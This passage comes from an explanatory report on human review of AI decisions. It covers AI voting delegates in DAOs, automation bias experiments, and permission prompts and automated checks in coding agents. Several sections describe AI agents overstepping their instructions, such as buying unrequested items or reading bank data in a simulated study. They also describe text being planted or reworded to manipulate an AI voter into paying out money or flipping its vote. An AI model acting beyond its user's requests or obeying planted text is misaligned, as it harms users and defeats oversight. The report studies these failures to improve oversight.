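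Capponi and colleagues used the token's price within three days of each vote as a measure of decision quality. The price rose after roughly half the decisions that the AI endorsed (46% to 52% in most categories) and after 46% to 48% of those that members adopted. They read this as evidence that the AI's decisions were economically sound. However, these rates are close to chance, and the two sets of decisions mostly overlap. Three days is also too short to learn whether a funded project delivered anything.

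A better test would use the roughly 250 proposals on which the AI and the members disagreed. People who had seen neither verdict could judge each proposal by a standard fixed in advance, such as whether the recipient finished the work. If the AI were right in most of those cases, members would have a reason to take its verdicts seriously.

The choice of test matters because some plans allow further automation only if the AI proves reliable. *QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) proposes three stages for DAOs. Members first score each option against weighted criteria, such as security and fit with the DAO's mission. AI agents then do the scoring while members keep the final say, and eventually the agents decide alone. Separate scores would let reviewers challenge a security score without reassessing the whole proposal. But a DAO that moved to the last stage because its AI agreed with past votes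 would automate its bad voting habits along with the good ones.

### Vitalik Buterin's AI stewards

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed giving each member a personal AI agent, or steward. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* describes stewards that learn from a user's past actions and vote in DAOs on the user's behalf. The stewards are meant to counter low turnout and reduce dependence on large token holders.

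Buterin sees a shortage of attention as the basic weakness of DAOs and democracies, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*. He also called it dystopian for AI to become the government, saying this produces "slop when AI is weak" and something far worse once AI is strong. His plan therefore uses many AI agents, each answerable to one person, instead of a single AI that decides for everyone.

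BeTrueCore objects that a steward interprets its owner's values instead of letting the owner express them directly by voting. It promotes a rival voting system that nobody has built yet, but the objection doesn't depend on that system. A member's past votes may be a poor guide to a new question, and a member who has changed their mind may not notice that the steward is still acting on their old views.

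Event Horizon's reply, made about its own agents, is that 1,000 agents representing their owners with 95% accuracy are better than ten people representing themselves perfectly. The arithmetic supports this if the errors are random. If 60% of members favour a proposal and 5% of the agents vote the wrong way at random, about 59% of the agents vote in favour and the proposal passes. Ten members drawn at random would produce a majority in favour only about 63% of the time.

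The argument fails if the errors all go the same way. Suppose 52% of members favour a proposal, but its wording leads 5% of all agents to vote no when their owners would have voted yes. Support falls to 47% and the proposal fails. A thousand stewards that run on the same model could easily share an error like this, just as signers can share a bad summary. The 95% is also an assumption. Event Horizon planned to ask owners afterwards whether they agreed with their agent's votes, but it also proposed to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction, which would count owners who had stopped paying attention as satisfied.

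Wording can change an AI's vote. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* describes a delegate that a political scientist trained on his or her own views about corporate governance. When given a shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks, the delegate recommended voting no, for the author's own reasons. It recommended yes after the author added text falsely claiming that large investors supported the proposal. The author took about ten minutes to find a way to change its vote.

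The author also built a system to imitate ISS, a firm that advises investors on shareholder votes. It agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals. Rewording proposals changed its recommendations less often, but the author still managed to reverse one. These are one person's trials on a few proposals, so they show that manipulation is possible but not how often it would work.

If a few AI systems cast most votes, proposers would have a strong reason to write for those systems instead of for members. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reports a similar warning from Buterin in September 2025, that if an AI allocated funds, people would plant instructions telling it to give them all the money. Personal stewards would spread control among their owners, but every steward would still read text written by people who want money.

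The political scientist concludes that AI should be one adviser among several and should not vote alone. That is sensible for large payments, but for routine matters, such as renewing a small software subscription, it would again leave members with more decisions than they can attend to, which is the problem stewards are meant to solve. A reasonable compromise would let a steward vote on small, reversible matters but require it to ask its owner about any payment above a limit set in ordinary code.

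### What Arbitrum's AI delegates did

Arbitrum tried AI delegates before Buterin made his proposal. In September 2024, its members voted to lend Event Horizon's pool the voting power of 7 million ARB (Arbitrum's token) for a year, according to L2BEAT, one of the DAO's larger delegates. The pool was meant to give people with few tokens a meaningful vote. They voted among themselves, and the pool then cast all 7 million for the winning side.

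Few people voted. A critic on the forum, in *Event Horizon Updates*, recalled a forecast of more than 2,600 voters and counted an average of 16 per proposal. Event Horizon concluded that voting was too much work, so it let people set up a voting AI agent by answering questions for less than two minutes. It reported that the number of voters rose from 10 to 150 in two weeks. But each agent keeps voting until its owner tells it otherwise, so the 150 may include many people who took part only once, when they set up their agent.

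A small pool was also easy to capture. About 30 voters took part around the time of the fake accounts, so 16 votes could have directed all 7 million ARB. Event Horizon responded by monitoring internet addresses, reading users' conversations with their agents and giving itself the power to freeze suspicious groups of agents, which it acknowledged made the pool more centralised. The tokens stayed with a group of key holders called the MSS, which could veto the pool's vote. Event Horizon also suggested that the pool should abstain whenever it was likely to decide a contentious vote. This would have made the experiment very safe, but the agents would have had no say in the contentious votes they could have decided.

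Members objected that they had approved a pool of people, not AI agents. L2BEAT proposed a vote on whether to leave the 7 million ARB in place, cut it to 100,000 or end the scheme. It favoured the cut, which would leave the pool about as influential as some active delegates but unable to swing a vote decisively. *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* records that the cut won and that the MSS began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury.

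The pool carried on with less power. In December 2025 it voted on a plan to pay active delegates, with 173 votes in favour, 187 against and 11 abstentions (hvax.eth, in *[ARBITRUM] Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program*). Under the winner-takes-all rule, this near tie would have put the pool's entire weight against the plan. The wider DAO passed it (Frisson, in *Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program*). Event Horizon had earlier considered splitting the pool's weight in proportion to its members' votes, which would have represented them much better.

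A few months later the voting had nearly stopped. The pool's January 2026 poll on another DAO's business, Event Horizon's *[COMPOUND] [Temperature Check] Compound Blue Deprecation* (2026), drew one vote. The April poll on moving 6,000 ether, worth about $13 million, drew none. A poll held at the same time by hvax.eth, in *[ARBITRUM] Improvements to the Arbitrum Audit Program*, also drew none. The poll pages don't explain why. Other providers were closing around then. Shreves's *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* reports that x23.ai, which made AI tools for 29 DAOs, shut down in September 2025, and that the voting platform Tally shut down in March 2026.

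Event Horizon had said its agents would vote forever, but an agent can vote only while someone runs the service. A DAO that relies on AI delegates for turnout may therefore lose many votes at once if a service closes. During the trial, a developer from x23.ai argued for dividing voting power among several providers and comparing them. That would have limited the loss if any one provider, including x23.ai, closed.

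An idle delegate can also make it harder for others to pass anything. Arbitrum's 2026 rule sets the required turnout at

quorum = min{maximum, max{α × D, baseline}}

where D is all the voting power that members have delegated and α is a fixed fraction. Between the baseline and the maximum, every token held by an idle delegate raises the quorum without adding to turnout. If α were 0.5, an idle delegate with 7 million ARB would raise it by 3.5 million. Delegated power should therefore expire if the delegate misses a set number of votes.

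### Cheques and general meetings

Co-operatives and associations had versions of these controls long before they had software. Many require two signatures on a cheque. If the treasurer and the chair must both sign, and each independently misses a bad payment 20% of the time, 4% of bad payments go out. If any two of five committee members may sign, and the treasurer keeps asking after a refusal, the figure rises to the 26.3% in the table. The treasurer is less likely to keep asking in a small association, because the person who refused will probably tell the others.

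The familiar way to get around the cheque rule is for the chair to sign a batch of blank cheques before going on holiday. Both signatures are genuine, but only one person has checked each payment. A key holder who lets software sign automatically on their behalf creates the same problem.

Two signatures work better when the signers have different interests. Event Horizon's *[COMPOUND] Renewing the Compound Governance Working Group (CGWG) 2026* (2026) proposes that the working group share a multisig with a separate foundation, which would review the group's work every quarter. The foundation would have less reason than the group's own members to approve a doubtful payment. A housing co-operative could likewise require one signature from outside the committee that proposed the spending.

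Ratification by a general meeting lets all members make the final decision on something their committee has agreed. If the committee made a contract conditional on the vote, the contract lapses if the meeting doesn't ratify it. Once the committee has paid, members can only complain or elect a new committee. Meetings are slow and often poorly attended, but members can question the treasurer face to face and hear the answer together, which is hard to do through a signing screen.

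The Arbitrum vote on Event Horizon was a late ratification of this kind. L2BEAT argued that the switch to AI needed members' approval, but the agents had been using the 7 million ARB for weeks by the time members voted. The original delegation could have required a new vote before any switch from human voters to AI, with the tokens returning to the treasury if nobody called one.

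## Why reviewers approve wrong suggestions

Extra signatures and longer veto windows help only if people are willing to disagree with the software. In experiments, many people approve wrong suggestions even when they have the evidence to reject them. They do this for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

### From cockpits to approval screens

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study of pilots whose automated checklist had an instruction to shut down the wrong engine. Seventy-five percent of them did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

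In 1999, Skitka and colleagues used a simulated flight task to study two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong prompt, as when a grants officer accepts the wrong score of 2 for the community hall. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because no prompt appeared, as when a treasurer overlooks a duplicate payment because the software raised no alert. Approval gates are better suited to errors of commission, because they only show reviewers what the software has produced.

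Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) linked both automation bias and automation complacency to attention, which people turn elsewhere when they trust a system too much. They also concluded that bias is stronger when software recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. Distraction can't be the whole explanation, because a later review, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias even in people with a single task, such as reading scans.

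Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who follow the software without looking at the contrary evidence from people who look at it and follow the software anyway. An officer who never opens the builders' quotes may need more time, or a rule that requires opening them. An officer who reads the quotes and still defers to the score needs a reason to trust their own reading. The clerk who has 18 seconds for each score arguably has neither problem. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias.

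| Cause | How it leads to a wrong approval | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned trust | The software was right the last 200 times | Showing reviewers which kinds of error it makes, and how often |
| Rare errors | A reviewer who meets one error a month stops expecting any | Adding known errors to the queue, or taking out the safest cases |
| Fatigue | The fiftieth request gets less attention than the fifth | Fewer requests, and breaks that reviewers choose |
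| Time pressure | The hourly target leaves no time to open the file | Fewer cases per reviewer |
| Weak incentives | Checking takes effort, and nobody notices a missed error | Telling reviewers what they missed, and making it as easy to reject as to approve |
| Shifted responsibility | The reviewer assumes that the software or its supplier will answer for the result | Naming the person who answers for the decision and giving them the power to refuse |
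| Missing information | The screen shows a payment but not the instruction behind it | Showing the instruction, the documents and the earlier steps |

Warnings are an easy response to learned trust, and the EU's AI Act relies partly on making people aware of automation bias. Warnings may help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found, in experiments set in a medical context, that they made people less likely to acquire an AI's biases. But Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist who studies how teachers check AI, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people also need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. A grants officer would probably learn more from ten past applications whose attachments the software missed than from a notice that AI can make mistakes.

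### Why better AI can mean less checking

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gives a model in which a reviewer checks less because the AI has improved. For each job applicant, an AI sends a recruiter a signal s between 0 and 1, and suitable applicants tend to get higher values. If a share p of all applicants are suitable, the probability that this one is suitable is

p × s^(a − 1) / [p × s^(a − 1) + (1 − p) × (1 − s)^(a − 1)]

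where a is the AI's precision. When a is 1, the signal carries no information, and as a grows the signal approaches certainty. The recruiter can also check the application personally. This costs C, a fraction of what a right decision is worth to the recruiter, and in the model it always gives the right answer. Checking therefore pays only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the recruiter follows the AI.

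Suppose half the applicants are suitable and C is 0.1. The model then gives these results:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Applications the recruiter checks | Wrong decisions by the recruiter using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 10% | 0.7% |

When the AI improves from 75% to 85%, the recruiter makes more wrong decisions, because by their own standards the saving in effort outweighs the extra errors. In effect, they have a private approval threshold of 10%. An employer with a threshold of 3.3% wants many checks that the recruiter has no reason to make. The employer could make checking easier or make errors matter more to the recruiter.

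### The experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each assessed the mathematical ability of 44 applicants, though only the last 32 applications counted. He built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international skills test, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% or about 85% of the time, or a nearly perfect one, and he told them how accurate it was.

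Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% accurate AI spent 10 seconds longer, while those with the 85% accurate AI spent about the same time as recruiters without AI. Recruiters therefore checked the better AI less, as the model predicts.

The effect on recruiters' decisions is much less clear. They were right 72% of the time without AI, about 75% with the weaker AI and about 74% with the better one. The difference between the two AIs could be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better only on a ten-point score that also reflected their confidence, and that result was borderline (p ≈ 0.05).

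Inattention also can't explain why recruiters with the 85% accurate AI scored only 74%, because accepting every recommendation would have scored 85%. For each 100 applications, these recruiters must have overturned about 11 more right recommendations than wrong ones. The experiment is good evidence that people spend less time checking better AI, but it gives little reason to buy worse AI.

### One dangerous command in each session

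Anthropic, an AI company, directly tested approval prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask most users to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares this with "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews the commands instead.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

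The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue may explain this fall, but people may also have learned to trust the prompts after seeing 50 harmless ones. The mammogram readers who showed no such fall were doing their main job at their own pace, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a programmer who is busy with something else.

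Anthropic was testing its own product, which is a reason for some caution. The testers also weren't risking their own code, and the article doesn't report how often they or the check blocked safe commands in this study. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

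In ordinary use, people reject only 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no. This doesn't show that they catch more errors in plans, since someone may reject a sound plan after changing their mind about what they want. But people see a plan once, before the work starts, and it contains enough for them to form an opinion. Wang and colleagues list approval of whole plans as one way that existing agents reduce fatigue.

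A treasurer could likewise approve a single schedule of the month's payments, listing each recipient and amount, instead of 60 separate requests. Ordinary software would then have to hold any payment that differed from the schedule. Otherwise, the approval would also cover payments the treasurer hadn't reviewed.

### From coding to finance

Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem* in June that bank leaders feared bored staff would miss mistakes by AI models that are usually right.

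The finance worker most like Anthropic's testers is a treasurer who approves AI-prepared payments on a phone between other tasks. The requests are short and nearly always harmless, and approving one takes a single tap. A catch rate of about 14% is believable under these conditions.

A loan officer with a full file may read 20 cases a day instead of hundreds of prompts, has training in credit, can phone the applicant, and may have to explain a bad loan to a manager. These differences should help the officer catch a larger share of wrong suggestions, though the coding study can't show how much larger.

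The errors also differ. Anyone who knows the language can recognize a dangerous command by reading it carefully, but a loan recommendation may be wrong because of something that isn't in the file, such as a lawsuit the applicant has already settled. An automated check can't detect that either, so the 89% figure probably applies to lending even less well than the 13.6% figure does. The 89% figure is more relevant to errors that software can find by comparing records, such as duplicate invoices and changed bank details.

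### Effort, bonuses and first impressions

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separated some of the causes by varying them at random. Its 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, but the researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, and the researchers scored only the other seven, four of which were wrong.

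Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error, while the rest only had to flag it. Those who had to type corrections flagged fewer figures, accepting more wrong ones but rejecting fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for participants' characteristics.

The result matters to any lender that requires officers to justify overrides in writing but not approvals. Such a rule probably leads officers to catch fewer wrong recommendations, but it also discourages them from overriding correct ones. If only 2% of recommendations are wrong, the lender might even make fewer errors in total, though more of the serious errors could get through. Requiring a written line for approvals too would give officers less reason to prefer approving.

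A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, but a bonus that small and limited is a weak test of incentives. Money also can't help people who don't know how to find the error. Beck and colleagues found that participants caught 82% of wrongly copied digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

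Whether the first three figures were right or wrong didn't affect later checking either. If trust in a system comes from experience, it seems to take more than three cases. Participants' existing attitudes mattered more, and those who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it. These results are weak grounds for a lender to recruit sceptics, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which gave suspicious participants an advantage. Sceptics also rejected more right answers, so they might do more harm than good with software that is right 98% of the time.

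### When a harsh mark comes from a machine

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether experts treat an AI's mistake differently from a colleague's. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the five answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, making the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to either a colleague or an AI.

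A teacher who accepted the suggested mark of 5 would be three points away from the fair mark. With the harsh suggestion, teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points when it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, marks were 0.3 points, or 22%, further from the fair mark with the AI label. With the lenient suggestion, the label made no reliable difference.

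The 22% has attracted most of the attention, but the 1.4 points may matter more. Even when a colleague had supplied the mark, teachers on average corrected only about half of an error that they could have found by counting to five. Much of the problem therefore comes from showing people any suggested answer before they form their own. (Whether it helps to hide the suggestion at first is a question about screen design.)

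Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they saw it as able and responsible. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%; these shares overlap, so they total more than 100%. This explanation is uncertain because teachers gave their ratings after choosing a mark and might have been justifying it. Teachers also rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with deferring to its ability.

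If lenders' staff behave the same way, they will be slower to correct an AI's wrong refusals than a colleague's. Making an officer responsible for refusals as well as bad loans would help, provided the officer also has the time and authority to overturn refusals.

### Approving without the facts

Some reviewers approve a wrong suggestion because the screen doesn't show the error. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent instead builds a file from the raw invoices and requests permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a careful person could easily approve.

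In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to review, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. The study was small and exploratory, but a drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

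With the extra information, the median decision took 39 seconds instead of 16, and volunteers refused 15 of 120 safe requests instead of 10. Catches rose by the same proportion, from 54 to 81. If both errors count equally, either version of the review reduces errors only when more than about 16% of requests are unsafe. In practice, paying a fraudster costs far more than delaying payment to an honest supplier, so the fuller version would often be worth the extra time.

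Poor information and fatigue can also reinforce each other, because people have less reason to keep reading requests they can't judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would actually do.

### People who reject good advice

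Some experts give AI too little weight. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish family doctors to assess written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a diagnostic result. Some doctors learned that the result came from an AI, and others that it came from an equally accurate dipstick, a familiar chemical test. Doctors adjusted their estimates 41% less for the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it.

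Bank staff can behave similarly. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission team behind the project, reported that they largely ignored the advice, so the equal rates are not evidence of blind trust. The advice still had some influence, since EU Policy Lab (2025) found that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

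Reviewers who accept every suggestion and those who ignore every suggestion both fail to separate right advice from wrong. Reviewers who lack relevant knowledge can accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. In one of Beck's tables, the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the accounting rule, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite research that complicates the remedies for learned trust. In it, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes began to avoid it, even though it outperformed them. A manager who shows loan officers only the software's worst failures could lead them to miss fewer errors but reject more correct suggestions. It would be safer to also show how often each type of failure occurs, so that officers know which suggestions to question and which to accept.

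### What a 97% approval rate can prove

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but the approval rate alone can't show that, because good and poor reviewers can have the same rate. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 loan recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and each approves 97%. One could have caught 18 of the wrong recommendations and overturned 12 right ones, while the other caught 3 and overturned 27 right ones.

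*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than confidence in the software. A supplier that treats a long run of approvals as permission to ask less often may therefore be responding to reviewers' exhaustion.

Changes in the rate are more informative than its level. If an update raises the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to 6%, an officer who catches 60% of errors should reject about 2.4 percentage points more than before. If the officer's rejection rate doesn't change, the lender has a reason to investigate. The most direct test is to plant an error and see who stops it. Anthropic did this, and its 13.6% result shows poor checking, which the 97% figure can't establish.

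### Should an automated check replace the reviewer?

The coding study seems to favour replacing human reviewers with an automated check. The check let through 116 dangerous commands, and testers stopped only six of those (5%), compared with about 15% of the commands the check blocked. The cases that were hard for the software were therefore mostly hard for people too. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% with the check alone to 89.6%.

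The check looked less reliable in an earlier test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A payment check could fail in the same way if a treasurer wrote "settle up with the builder" and the software paid the final instalment before anyone had inspected the kitchen. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

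One compromise is to run an automated check first and have a person review whatever it flags. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven. A second group reviewed only ten actions, including all seven bad ones, after the check had allowed eight harmless ones, and blocked 54% of the seven.

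The check flagged every bad action, but people still approved 46% of them. The prompts described each action in the same words whether or not a check had flagged it, so people had no new reason to be suspicious. Some people may also have welcomed the extra help, since most approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, but chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the bad actions referred to them.

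Blocking all ten actions outright would have stopped the seven bad ones and three that the user needed. Reviewers could approve those three, but they also approved about three of the seven bad ones. Outright blocking therefore suits ordinary payments better than emergency hardship grants, where a person should promptly review each blocked grant.

A community fund could therefore let software block duplicate payments, changed bank details and amounts that don't match the approved text. Only a second person who sees the reason for a block could lift it. The fund's officers would then have more time for questions that need soft information, such as whether a new group can run the project. They should also read a random sample of what the check allowed, because a good check makes few errors and people who trust it are less likely to look for them.

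A lender that drops the human reviewer also has to follow the rules on solely automated decisions, because software that checks other software does not count as human involvement, however accurate it is.

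## How the review screen changes decisions

The review screen determines whether a reviewer learns why software blocked a payment. Small changes to the screen can alter how many outputs people approve, but people who approve fewer outputs don't necessarily catch more errors. A red warning might lead a grants officer to reject more recommendations, both wrong and right. Researchers separate a greater tendency to reject from a better ability to spot errors using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people distinguish a signal, such as a faint sound, from background noise.

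### Sensitivity and criterion

At an approval gate, the signal is a wrong output, and the reviewer's task is to flag it. We can assume that every output gives the reviewer some doubt. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer flags an output when the doubt passes a personal limit.

Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer tells right from wrong. It is the distance between the average doubt that wrong outputs cause and the average doubt that right ones cause, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, measures readiness to flag. It is the position of the reviewer's limit, counted from the midpoint between the two averages, so a higher c means fewer flags. (This c has nothing to do with the cost of a reviewer's time in the threshold formula.) The formulas are

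d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer flags, F is the share of right outputs the reviewer flags, and z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.65) is about 0.39 and z(0.10) is about −1.28.

A reviewer who flags 65% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones therefore has a d′ of about 1.67 and a c of about 0.45. If she flagged 10% of both, her d′ would be 0, because her flags would say nothing about which outputs were wrong. The same sensitivity can produce very different results:

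| Criterion, with d′ at 1.67 | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.45 | 65% | 10% |
| 0.79 | 52% | 5% |
| 0.93 | 46% | 4% |

None of these rows is best for every organisation. With p, L and G as in the threshold formula, the criterion that loses the least money is

c = ln[(1 − p)G / (pL)] / d′

For the hall kitchen, a wrong payment costs £2,000 and a false override costs £500. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the best criterion is about 0.93, so the reviewer in the example flags too readily. If her queue holds only doubtful cases, of which 20% are wrong, the best criterion is 0, so she doesn't flag readily enough. She can adjust only if somebody tells her what share of her queue is probably wrong.

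These measures also help interpret earlier experiments. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw only a short description refused 45% of unsafe requests and about 8% of safe ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.26 and a criterion (c) of 0.75. Those who also saw the exact details and a log of earlier steps had a d′ of 1.60 and a c of 0.35. By a rough calculation, the change in criterion is too large to be chance, but the change in sensitivity could be. The fuller screen made people readier to refuse, and it may also have made them better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

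### Same accuracy, different mistakes

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used signal detection to compare screens. In each puzzle, 290 people in the UK judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. The AI help came from GPT-4 and was right 70% of the time. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation and cues about uncertainty, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Everyone did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

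People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, although neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed reliably between the groups. Compared with having no AI, the criterion (how much evidence people needed) was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.21 lower with a recommendation and tools for exploring the evidence, and 0.34 lower with an explanation and uncertainty cues. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a criterion close to that of the group with no AI. They took the longest, at 48.5 seconds a puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for a recommendation alone. People who knew more about such puzzles did better at them, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

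The study shows that people using different screens can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistake. It doesn't show that people became more willing to approve whatever the AI proposed, because the AI could recommend either answer and a "hit" meant correctly spotting a theme, not catching an AI error. Suppose a grants screen moved the reviewer in the example 0.34 towards approval, from 0.45 to 0.79. In 1,000 recommendations with 50 wrong, she would miss about 24 errors instead of about 18, but make 50 false overrides instead of 95. The fund would lose from this change only if a missed error cost more than about seven times as much as a false override. A manager who tracked only accuracy couldn't tell whether the fund had gained or lost.

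Seeing a recommendation can also make people overconfident. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports MIT research on people who mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. Suppose a grants officer starts with no view either way, reads a budget and thinks it 70% likely to be sound. The AI has read the same budget and gives the same estimate. If the officer treats the two estimates as independent, the combined chance is about 84%, although the AI's estimate adds no new evidence. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes the researchers' model, which identifies when an AI assistant is likely to improve a team's accuracy and when it will reduce it. A review screen can help by listing the documents the AI read, so that the officer knows whether its agreement adds anything.

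Adding a recommendation doesn't reliably improve decisions. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decisions, whereas people gained when they used AI to create content. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI. Alex Moehring, an economist interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025), also found that fact-checkers and radiologists gained little from AI advice.

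### The MIT Solve experiment

Before MIT Solve built its live screening tool, it took part in a field experiment on what screeners should see. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that 228 people made 3,002 decisions on 48 proposals. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, gives most of the details.

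The 48 proposals were drawn at random from 531 submissions to a 2024 challenge on health equity. The screeners were 72 experts (Solve staff or reviewers) and 156 students and recent graduates. They used five criteria to decide whether each proposal should go forward. Solve's staff considered three objective: whether the proposal had reached the prototype stage, addressed the challenge and relied on technology. They considered the other two subjective: whether the application was complete and understandable, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

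GPT-4 judged all 48 proposals against each criterion. It recommended passing 20 and rejected 11 on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones. Each screener used two of three screens, in random order. The "human-only" screen had no recommendation, the second showed the AI's pass or fail on each criterion, and the third added a written explanation to those results. All three, including the human-only screen, offered an AI-written summary of the proposal in a separate tab.

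| | Human only | AI without explanation | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Matches when the AI said fail | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Matches when the AI said pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Proposals that screeners passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Showing the AI's recommendation raised agreement with it by 19 percentage points. Adding an explanation raised agreement by only two more points overall, but the effect depended on the criterion. When the AI rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, screeners working alone passed it 76% of the time. That fell to 56% with the recommendation alone and to about 45% with an explanation. When the AI rejected a proposal on objective grounds, the explanation made no reliable difference. Experts and students reacted in much the same way, except that explanations of recommendations to pass influenced mainly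 the students.

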